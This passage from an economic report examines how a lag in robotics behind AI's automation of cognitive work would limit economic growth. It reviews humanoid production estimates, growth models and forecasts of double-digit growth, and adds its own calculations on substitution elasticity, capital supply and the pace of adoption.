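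Warehouse picking was the most advanced example. Amazon's Vulcan arm picked items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, and requested help when it failed. A humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, but at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

Robots did much worse on less structured tasks. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its robots on household challenges that included washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out. The robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time, even after training on each task, according to Rivière and Denain. In the best attempt the pair found at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot held wooden planks in place while a person put in the screws.

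They identify transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining, as the main obstacle. A robot that has learned to open one door may not be able to open the next. Folding laundry and tidying were partial exceptions, since robots had done both in homes where they hadn't been trained. Manufacturers can arrange a factory to suit robots, but a construction site changes every day. Construction is also one of the industries that would have to expand fastest in an investment boom.

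Speed is a smaller problem. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work longer hours. A robot working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does about 35 hours of human work a week, roughly as much as one full-time worker.

### Factories and gearboxes

Even perfect control software would have few robots to run on. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots were mostly for research and marketing. Robotic arms do far more useful work, but their output was doubling only every eight years.

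They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Output would rise little at first, because a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object and two years or more in most Western countries. Labor for the factories would not be a serious constraint. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

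The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs one at every major joint. Current production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought reducers. Production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. A robot with highly dexterous hands would need several times as many reducers, so the robots that could do the widest range of jobs would also be the hardest to produce in quantity.

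Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder's simulation reaches tens of millions within a few years. Part of the difference may be that Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers run the expansion.

Wartime production shows how fast an expansion like this can be. Annual growth in US fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, once the government redirected whole industries. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

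These production figures and the doubling times above give a rough estimate of how much of the lag is due to hardware. The table shows how long it would take to make a billion humanoids, enough to match about a billion workers, starting when capable software arrives at the end of 2027. It assumes that no robot wears out.

| Humanoids made per year at the end of 2030 | Output then doubles every year | Output then doubles every 2.5 years |
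| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 11 years | 21 years |
| 10 million | 9 years | 15 years |

Growth would speed up long before the billionth robot, since each one eases the bottleneck a little. A single rich country could also automate faster than the world as a whole. The United States has about 60 million workers outside the occupations that Korinek and colleagues call cognitive. If it received every humanoid built in the fastest case, it could have one for each of those workers within five to six years. Other kinds of robots would help too, especially in farming and transport, where a humanoid body has few advantages.

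These times are counted from when the software is ready, and nobody can date that with much confidence. The 80-year figure is weak evidence for a long lag, because it depends on an extreme cost ratio and on growth in computing power far below the recent rate. But a lag of only two or three years looks implausible for the world as a whole unless AI greatly speeds up factory construction or the robot build-out starts well before AI has automated cognitive work. An early build-out is quite possible, given how much companies already invest in humanoids that can't yet do much.

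### Training data, raw materials and regulation

Robots can collect their own training data once companies use them widely, and Denain and Rivière expect this to speed up later progress. Reaching that point is difficult because few companies will buy robots that can't yet do useful work. Robots can start in warehouses, though data from picking boxes may be of little use for plumbing. Companies also train robots on recordings of people operating them remotely. Binder says this training is why robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. AI that could learn from far fewer examples, as people do, would need less data, but current models have not shown that ability in robotics.

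Raw materials matter less for the length of the lag, because shortages would appear only once the economy was much larger. Binder notes that mining accounts for about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. Oil would run short first, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that using solar panels to multiply the world's energy supply by 100 would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and estimated deposits. Miners would have to use much poorer ores, or engineers would have to find substitutes.

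Regulation could delay robots for longer. Binder replies, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that strict rules in one place would only move the growth elsewhere, since any country that allowed automated factories would soon out-produce the rest. This argument is persuasive for goods that countries can trade, but less so for physical services, which people have to receive where they live. A hospital in Ohio can buy robot-made beds from abroad, but if the state doesn't allow robots to lift patients, the hospital's staff will still have to do it.

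## What economic reviews conclude

Until robots catch up with AI, the economy will still depend on work that only people can do. Most economists who write broadly about AI and growth treat this as one case of a more general problem, in which a few tasks that still need people limit growth. Few of them model robots separately, so their conclusions only partly apply to an economy where AI has automated cognitive work but not physical work.

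### Models with faster growth before full automation

In the latest version of their review, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, Trammell and Korinek sort growth models by what machines take over, without judging how likely each case is. Automating production speeds up growth dramatically in almost every model. Automating research alone might have only a moderate effect, but it could also produce even more explosive growth.

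| What machines do | Long-run effect on growth | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All production | Growth rate keeps rising | Nothing essential |
| Production of buildings and equipment | Growth rate keeps rising, if σ is 1 in consumer goods | Part of the work behind consumer goods |
| Research, where ideas quickly get harder to find | Moderately faster growth | Production |
| Research, where ideas get harder to find only slowly | Output becomes infinite at a finite date | Production |
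| Research, where extra researchers soon stop helping | Moderately faster growth | Production |
| Research, where new inventions soon wipe out the profits from earlier ones | Unclear | Production |

If robots can build factories, power plants and more robots without help, the stock of capital can grow very fast, even while restaurants and hospitals still need people. If σ is 1 in consumer goods and capital's share there is 40 percent, 30 percent growth in capital makes consumption grow 11 percent a year. If σ is below 1, consumption growth falls back to the rate at which human work improves. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on σ being exactly 1. The case also requires robots in factories and on building sites from the start. They add in a note that there is little sign so far of such rapid growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

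Cognitive-only automation is closer to the cases where machines do research and people do production. If machines do the research, technology (A) improves at a rate proportional to

A^(λ − β) · L^λ

Here L is the number of workers, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines to do research. If λ is larger than β, this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research and growth explodes, even though people still do all the production.

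The usual estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is one third, which is too low for an explosion. Another estimate, which corrects for a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded, is three fifths. Automated research could avoid that decline by using many copies of the best AI model. If λ/β is three fifths and the population grows 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year. For software, λ/β appears to be above 1, and for computer chips it may be about 5. Automating research could therefore cause explosive growth in computing while having a much smaller effect on industries such as construction.

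Research effort could grow quickly for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. But extra researchers eventually stop helping. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gives the example that engineers trying to speed up an assembly line can achieve only so much in five minutes, however many of them there are. He adds that people can err in either direction when they notice a new bottleneck. Human researchers are slow partly because they communicate slowly, and large AI systems might not have that problem.

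### Steady growth with physical work as the fixed input

Trammell and Korinek also model an economy with one input that can't grow, usually land, and note that certain human skills could play the same role. With σ equal to 1, growth settles at

growth of output = growth of TFP / income share of the fixed input

The formula gives a rough estimate of steady growth if robotics lags behind software for a long time and physical work is the fixed input. Suppose TFP grows 1 percent a year, the workforce stays constant and labor receives 60 percent of GDP. Before AI, all labor is the fixed input, and output grows 1.7 percent a year. If software automates 34 percent of labor, physical work receives 40 percent of GDP and growth rises to 2.5 percent. If software automates 62 percent, growth rises to 4.4 percent.

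This increase in growth lasts, unlike a one-time rise in output, because the economy can keep adding computers in place of cognitive workers. Faster research would raise all these growth rates in proportion. But if σ is below 1, the increase is temporary.

### What Trammell and Korinek expect of robots

Trammell and Korinek describe robotics as advancing, but more slowly than the automation of cognitive work. They think that automating research might by itself produce only a temporary boom, but that in practice it would also speed up the development of machines that can do everything else, which would help end the lag in robotics.

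Rising wages also make robots worth buying, even if robots themselves don't improve. In their model, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds

(cost of a robot that replaces one worker) × α / (1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. With the Anthropic Institute's figures for the United States, capital per worker is about $700,000 and α is 0.4. A robot that could fully replace an average worker would therefore be worth buying at up to about $1 million, or somewhat less because robots wear out faster than buildings. Humanoids already cost far less than that, so what holds robots back is mainly what they can do, not what they cost.

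Learning may be the slowest part of automating physical work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI might need about 10,000 times as much data as a person to learn a comparable skill, and that the data needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. At that pace, AI would match human data efficiency in about 13 years. Robots have far less training data than language models, so if data is the main obstacle, 13 years is a plausible rough estimate of how far physical automation would lag behind cognitive automation.

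### How Jones and Tonetti choose σ

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy weak links. How much weak links hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as an upper limit on σ.

If cashiers' wages rise, a supermarket can spend less on checkout and more on other tasks, or it can install self-checkout machines. Only the first response depends on σ between tasks, but the estimates include both.

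Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3 is the mean in a review of many such studies, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The argument supports a value below about 0.7, but not 0.3 specifically. σ should be below 0.3 if the review's mean is right, but 0.5 is quite possible if the highest estimates are right.

Historical data give another reason to prefer a low value of σ. At σ = 0.5, US productivity data since 1950 imply that people's skill at individual tasks and general efficiency together declined by at least 0.9 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the implied decline is only 0.1 percent. A sustained decline seems unlikely, so the lower value fits better. But the calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the decline at σ = 0.3 disappears.

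Jones and Tonetti use the same data to examine a scenario that resembles a robotics lag, in which machines continued to improve after 1950 but took over no new tasks. They calculate that the US private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth, because better machines help less and less when the tasks they can't do stay the same.

The value of σ has since fallen further. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post critical of Jones and Tonetti, gives it as 0.2. A new result in the journal version of Jones's essay, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is consistent with that value. It finds that replacing all cognitive labor, which Jones there counts as 50 percent of inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The ceiling formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.2,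 compared with 35 percent at 0.3 and 100 percent at 0.5.

The result is close to the 18 percent in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft only because the effects of the larger share of cognitive work and the lower σ cancel out. Both calculations hold physical work and other capital fixed, unlike the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which automating only part of cognitive work can raise GDP by more than 19 percent.

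### Jones and Tonetti's simulations to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines improve as they have across the private business sector since 1950. In the other, they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry.

If historical patterns continue, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth stayed constant. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 raise the 2040 growth rate in this faster scenario to about 13 percent.

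Growth on the faster path starts above 4 percent a year, which is already too high, at about twice the US trend. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the actual economy to fall between them.

Neither path describes cognitive-only automation, because the model has no separate physical sector and machines keep taking over tasks of every kind throughout the simulation. Even in the version where some tasks always need people, those are only 3 percent of the total. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades are mostly physical, or at least done in person: caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and teaching kindergarten. A long robotics lag would leave people with far more than 3 percent of tasks, so growth would fall below the simulated path once software had automated all the cognitive tasks.

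The model's long-run results are also very sensitive to σ. On the slower path, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but only after more than a century. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives about 7 percent at σ = 0.2 and explosive growth at σ = 0.5. The simulations are more useful for showing that acceleration could take decades than for predicting the eventual growth rate.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

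In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but doubt that output will do the same. For advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

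One suggestion in economic reviews is to think first about how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people 100 times as rich as today.

Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary growth model can produce double-digit growth, because automation removes labor as a bottleneck. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

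- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People continue to spend a lot on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first two depend most on physical work.

#### Fast automation across the economy

The task model in Trammell and Korinek's review gives an idea of how fast automation would have to be. Suppose capital is plentiful and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then grows in proportion to

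(share of today's human tasks still left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Average growth over 15 years | Size of the economy afterwards | Human tasks automated at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 38% | 29% |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 63% | 51% |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 80% | 68% |

Estimates of the cognitive share of work range from 34 to 62 percent, depending on how broadly cognitive work is defined. Software alone could therefore plausibly double the economy in 15 years. Growth of 10 percent a year would require automating nearly all cognitive work under the broadest definition, and robots as well under the narrower one. Growing the economy tenfold would require robots under either definition.

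Machines would also have to take over tasks much faster than before. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. Growth of 10 percent a year would require automating 4.7 to 6.5 percent a year for 15 years, roughly three to four times the past rate. AI might reach that pace in office work. Sustaining it in physical work would require capable robots to be in wide use well before the mid-2030s, which would be difficult at the production rates that Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

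#### Continued spending on what AI automates

When σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever AI makes cheap, so even very fast growth in its output eventually adds little to GDP.

If automated work starts at a third of GDP and its output grows 30 percent a year while everything else grows 2 percent, GDP grows 11 percent in the first year. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, automated work gets cheaper so quickly that its share of spending falls to 13 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten. GDP growth falls to 5.6 percent and then 3.2 percent, even though automated output is still growing 30 percent a year.

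If σ were above 1, as Barnett argues it is for remote and physical work, the automated share would grow instead and this condition would easily hold. Moll and Imas list several reasons spending might move elsewhere: messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, relational goods, and any other goods people want but machines can't fully produce.

Robots would ease only some of the limits on growth. Good robots could do much of the messy work on a building site, but they couldn't create more land in central London. They also couldn't easily replace relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as possible examples. They are less worried about scarce materials and energy, because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and that share isn't clearly rising.

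#### Whether all five conditions are necessary

The condition about buyers and investment is the demand problem Nolan raised about the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Jones shares the concern about cyberattacks because, when production depends on many links, damage to one link can do great harm. Weak links may therefore delay AI's benefits and bring its harms sooner.

Requiring all five conditions is too strict, at least for a short boom. Growth reaches 15.4 percent for a year in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with no robots and almost no gain from faster research. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows 18 percent a year without any automated research. Moll and Imas have a stronger case against a decade of double-digit growth, because booms like the one in the extreme scenario fade once AI has taken over the available cognitive work.

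### The bet on US growth through 2033

Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will not grow 15 percent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the terms as described by the economist Arnold Kling. Output per person would have to rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, so a recovery from a recession wouldn't count. Moll pays $80,000 if that happens and receives $20,000 if it doesn't. MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have taken the other side of the bet, and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's side.

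At those odds, the bet favors MacAskill and Patel over Moll if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent, so taking it doesn't require them to think that 15 percent growth is likely.

The bet is also a poor test of Moll and Imas's broader claim. Moll would still win if the US economy grew 12 percent in 2032 or boomed in 2036, though either would contradict the claim. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would only just reach the bet's threshold, because part of its 15.4 percent growth comes from a growing population.

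### The historical case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review is one of the fullest statements of the case that AI could greatly accelerate growth. Besiroglu summarized the historical argument in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk. Farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial economies have grown much faster than farming ones. On this view, another acceleration of similar size would fit the historical pattern, and 150 years of steady US growth is the exception.

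The review also suggests that AI could restore a feedback loop that once drove economic growth. For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people came up with more ideas, some of which increased the supply of food. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. With AI, a larger economy could pay for more AI workers, whose work would make the economy larger still.

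This argument assumes robots or something equivalent. Extra people in a farming society could both plow fields and invent plows, but AI workers confined to computers could only do the inventing. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. Even then, they don't claim high confidence, and they list physical bottlenecks among the main uncertainties.

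History may also be a poor guide because growth has changed. Trammell points out in the Epoch AI interview that early growth mostly meant more people living in much the same way, while modern growth comes from new and better products. Besiroglu's opponent in the debate warned that a model becomes less reliable the more conditions differ from those it was built to explain.

### Current forecasts of double-digit growth

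Moll and Imas collected several forecasts from people close to AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts growth rates of 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

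| Forecast | Growth | Does it assume robots? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% a year | Not stated in the remark Moll and Imas cite |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | Yes, including robot factories that copy themselves |
| Douglas | Doublings in the 2030s | Not stated in the remark Moll and Imas cite |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Yes, general-purpose robots around 2030 |

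Growth in Amodei's range is possible without robots for a few years, as the extreme scenario shows. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year, which would be far above what any model of cognitive-only automation predicts. But Douglas doesn't say how many doublings he expects, and two doublings in ten years would mean growth of 15 percent a year.

Bayesian Investor's July 2026 post gives the clearest reply to the weak-links argument. It responds to Jones and Tonetti, but it also bears on Moll and Imas's condition about fast automation. Bayesian Investor concedes that human tasks limit growth while people still have to do them, but argues that once robots can do those tasks too, σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and energy and other physical inputs become the new limits. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti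 to when robots will match people at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti expect it in the 2040s or later.

The logic behind a forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 is sound, but the date is hard to defend. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data, so the main obstacle is ordinary hardware engineering. But Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots still struggled to apply what they had learned to new objects and places. Factories would also need years to build enough robots. Reaching 30 percent growth by 2040 would therefore require both an early breakthrough in robotics and an increase in robot production near the fast end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

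Not all forecasters who expect robots soon expect explosive growth. According to EconoTimes, Gad Levanon predicts a second AI investment boom that includes robots and driverless trucks, but he expects US growth to average only 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

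## Which assumptions separate modest from explosive projections

Forecasters who make the same assumptions about robots can still project different growth rates, because their models also differ in how much work counts as cognitive, how easily it replaces physical work and how fast capital can grow. In the table, "excluded" means assuming that AI doesn't help with physical work within the forecast period.

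| Model | Cognitive share | σ | Capital | Robotics lag | Horizon | Projected growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | Not needed | Left out | Excluded | 10 years | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of GDP | Not needed | Left out | Excluded | 10 years | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | 62% of workers | 0.5 | ε = 3 | Excluded | To January 2030 | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% in the final year |
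| Barnett | 34% of tasks | 0.5 to 10 | None in the model | Fixed | Not specified | 7% to over 25% a year if the gain takes ten years |
| Kording and Marinescu | 70% of workers | 0.6 | Physical capital fixed, AI capital doubles every 6 to 24 months | Fixed, with no end | 10 years | 9 to 12% a year with income shares, 20 to 34% with published values |
| Bara | Half of output | 1 | Computing power grows 22% a year | Compute cost, 80 years | About 100 years | 10.5% a year during the lag |
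| *GATE* | Not separated | 0.6 | A planner invests heavily in advance | Compute cost, 2 to 4 years | To full automation | 23% in 2027 |
| Korinek and Suh | Not separated | 0.5 | Households choose how much to save | None | 5 to 20 years to full automation | Up to 18% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti | Not separated | 0.3 | Machines improve at past rates or as fast as computers | None | To 2075 | 2.5% by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 |

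Some figures in the last column are for TFP and others for GDP, and some are averages while others are for peak years, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences don't correspond to differences in the elasticity of substitution, σ. Projections with σ = 0.5 range from 2.4 to 18 percent a year, so something else must account for much of the disagreement.

### Changing one assumption at a time

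Korinek and colleagues solve their model exactly, so one assumption can be changed while the others are held constant. Suppose AI does all the work of cognitive occupations at negligible cost, while people do all the physical work. Suppose also that everyone who loses an office job finds a physical one, and that no new office tasks appear. The results below are this report's own calculation, because the published scenarios stop before AI does half of cognitive work.

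Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers. Once they have all moved, the physical workforce is 1/(1 − 0.624), or 2.66, times as large as before. Let r be the rental price of capital and Y output, both relative to an economy without AI. Labor's share of income, which starts at 60 percent, becomes

s = 1 − 0.4·r^(1 − σ)

and output is

Y = 2.66^(1/(1 − σ)) × (s/0.6)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Investors supply r^ε times as much capital as before. Firms want to rent exactly that amount when Y = r^(ε + σ), which determines r. At σ = 0.5, the results are:

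| Supply of capital | Rental price | Capital stock | Labor's share of income | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed (ε = 0) | 4.25 times | Unchanged | 17% | 2.1 times |
| ε = 3 | 1.65 times | 4.5 times | 49% | 5.7 times |
| Perfectly elastic | Unchanged | 7.1 times | 60% | 7.1 times |

Two checks support these figures. First, physical work originally earns 22.6 percent of GDP (0.6 × 0.376), so the CES function from the restaurant example gives 1/(0.4 + 0.226/2.66) = 2.06 for fixed capital, which matches the first row. Second, with the extreme scenario's inputs, the full equations reproduce the 43 percent GDP gain that the scenario would have at full employment.

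A 7.1-fold gain adds about 22 percentage points to ordinary annual growth if it takes 10 years and about 7 if it takes 30. The next table starts from the ε = 3 case and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption changed | Output | Extra growth over 10 years | Over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.7 times | 19% a year | 6.0% a year |
| Capital is fixed | 2.1 times | 7.5% | 2.4% |
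| Capital is perfectly elastic | 7.1 times | 22% | 6.7% |
| σ is 0.25 | 3.4 times | 13% | 4.2% |
| σ is 0.75 | 29 times | 40% | 12% |
| Cognitive work is 34% of labor | 2.1 times | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Displaced workers stay idle | 2.4 times | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| AI makes cognitive work 2.2 times as productive, not free | 2.4 times | 9.3% | 3.0% |

Raising σ to 0.75 has the largest effect, but four of the other changes each cut the gain by more than half. The last row uses the gain per task from the extreme scenario. AI that costs nearly half as much as the workers it replaces needs a lot of equipment, which leaves less capital for the rest of the economy. If AI made cognitive work ten times as productive, output would rise fourfold.

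The assumptions also reinforce one another, since elastic capital raises output much more when σ is high. With perfectly elastic capital, output rises 3.7-fold at σ = 0.25 and 50-fold at σ = 0.75. With fixed capital, it rises 1.3-fold and 5.6-fold. Trammell explains why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*: if capital is nearly useless without workers to operate it, its return falls quickly as people accumulate more.

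With the cautious value for every assumption (σ = 0.25, a cognitive share of 34 percent, fixed capital and idle workers), the gain shrinks to 8 percent, or 0.8 percent a year over ten years and less than 0.3 percent a year over 30. Using the generous values instead raises output 50-fold, or 48 percent a year over ten years. The same equations can therefore produce the entire range of published projections, even though in every case AI does all cognitive work and robots do nothing.

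### Complements limit the size of the gain, not its speed

In the calculation, cognitive and physical work are complements (σ is below 1 throughout), as economists who expect modest growth often argue. Output therefore has a ceiling, but in most rows that ceiling is several times current output, and an economy that reached it within ten years would grow at double-digit rates on the way.

The ceiling depends on how capital and displaced workers respond, as well as on σ. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by 22 percent if capital is fixed and displaced workers stay idle, but fourfold if capital is perfectly elastic and everyone moves to physical work. Jones and Tonetti hold capital and physical work fixed, which is partly why their own estimates are small.

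Peak growth depends on how quickly the gain arrives. If adoption follows an S-curve and the middle 80 percent of the gain takes T years, AI adds about 1.1 × ln(gain)/T to growth at the peak. The table shows how short T must be for total growth, including 2 percent of ordinary growth, to reach a given rate.

| Case | Output | Longest T for 10% growth | Longest T for 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
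| ε = 3, σ = 0.5 | 5.7 times | 25 years | 8 years |
| Capital is fixed | 2.1 times | 11 years | 3 years |
| σ is 0.25 | 3.4 times | 18 years | 6 years |
| σ is 0.75 | 29 times | 49 years | 15 years |

Double-digit growth is possible in every row within a plausible time for adopting a new technology. Growth of 30 percent is much harder to reach. With σ at or below 0.5, it would require most of the gain to arrive within eight years, and the economy to build several times its present capital stock in that time.

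### Whether saving can pay for the transition

In the ε = 3 case, the capital stock has to grow 4.5-fold on top of its ordinary growth. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at 3.5 years of GDP and depreciation at 5 percent a year. If the transition took ten years, the US would have to invest about 82 percent of its GDP at the start and 64 percent at the end. If it took 30 years, those shares would be 43 and 33 percent. The 19 percent a year in the table is therefore out of reach without enormous foreign investment or much cheaper capital goods. The 30-year version needs a saving rate that is high but not absurd.

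*Saving for the Machines* (2026), by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, presents a model in which saving alone determines whether growth is ordinary or double-digit. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the economy in one simulation grows 11.7 percent a year if households choose the best saving rate for themselves. With the same technology, it grows only 2.2 percent a year if saving stays at 23 percent, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025.

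The gap is so large because faster growth requires much more investment. To grow at rate g, an economy has to invest a share of GDP equal to (g + depreciation rate) × (capital/GDP). With the Anthropic Institute's figures, growth of 2.2 percent requires investing 25 percent of GDP, which is close to Fernández-Villaverde's benchmark. Growth of 11.7 percent requires 58 percent, about the same as the 56 percent that households invest in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. A fully automated economy might need less capital per dollar of output, in which case it could grow faster with less saving.

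It is unclear whether people would save that much. Fernández-Villaverde argues that they would save more mainly because automation shifts income toward the owners of capital. Returns on saving would also rise. In the model, the real yield on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives, and in the ε = 3 calculation above, the net return on capital rises by a similar amount, from 6.5 to about 14 percent. The actual ten-year real yield was 2.77 percent on October 20, 2026, so bond investors did not seem to expect such a boom soon.

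Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, explain why saving might rise only gradually. In their model, households build up wealth but lose it at random times, for example when a fortune passes to heirs who don't preserve it. Some households must therefore always be rebuilding wealth, which they do only if the return on it exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. This gap grows with capital's share of income. Automation increases that share, so it raises the return permanently. Wealth grows in response, but the economy takes decades to reach its new level. At the value of ε that Korinek and colleagues chose, a one-percentage-point increase in the return raises the capital stock by about 26 percent.

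*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines a threshold for this process, called breakaway, which an economy reaches when the income from capital and artificial workers generates enough saving to maintain its existing automation and pay for more. In the ε = 3 calculation, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 51 percent. Even if owners saved all of it, they couldn't finance a ten-year transition, but they could pay for most or all of a 30-year one.

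Governments may want some of that income for other purposes. In Fernández-Villaverde's benchmark calculation, households with no savings lose the equivalent of 40 to 67 percent of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on trend for a while would cost up to a fifth of GDP. If the money came from people who would otherwise have invested it, the transition would take longer.

Some evidence suggests that capital flows toward AI as the price of capital rises. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) studied loans from large US banks from early 2023 onward. Credit commitments for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, although the suppliers' interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. But banks can shift lending from one industry to another without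 anyone saving more, and such shifts can't supply an economy that needs 4.5 times as much capital in total.

Extra capital matters less when the gains are small. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, a measure that normally includes the effect of extra capital per worker. That is only about 1.5 times its estimate for TFP growth. By contrast, extra capital turns a doubling of output into a sevenfold increase in the calculation above.

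### How quickly firms adopt AI

Adoption affects the timing of the gain in almost every model, but few models explain adoption. Korinek and colleagues assume that it follows an S-curve, and *GATE* assumes that firms use new AI abilities almost as soon as they exist. Moll and Imas include fast automation across the economy among their five conditions for double-digit growth.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan model the delay directly. In their model, a better technology does little for a firm until it has built up intangible capital, for example by training workers and reorganizing production. People who do that work aren't making goods, so measured TFP first falls and then rises as adoption proceeds, a path economists call a productivity J-curve. The surge in AI investment and the ordinary TFP growth of recent years fit the early phase of this curve, but they would also fit a technology that never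 raises productivity.

Slow adoption can remove the boom without reducing the eventual gain. If the middle 80 percent of the 5.7-fold gain took 30 years, about as long as electricity took to raise productivity, growth would peak at about 9 percent a year. Robots might also arrive in the meantime. The lag formula gives a robotics lag of 4 to 81 years, depending on the cost ratio and the growth of computing power. If adoption takes 30 years and the robotics lag is 15, robots start raising the ceiling on output before the economy approaches it, and the slowdown that most models of cognitive-only automation predict may never appear.

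Rapid adoption combined with a long lag would produce a short boom and then many years of slow growth, as in the simulations that cap automation at 60 percent of tasks.

### What could keep growth accelerating without robots

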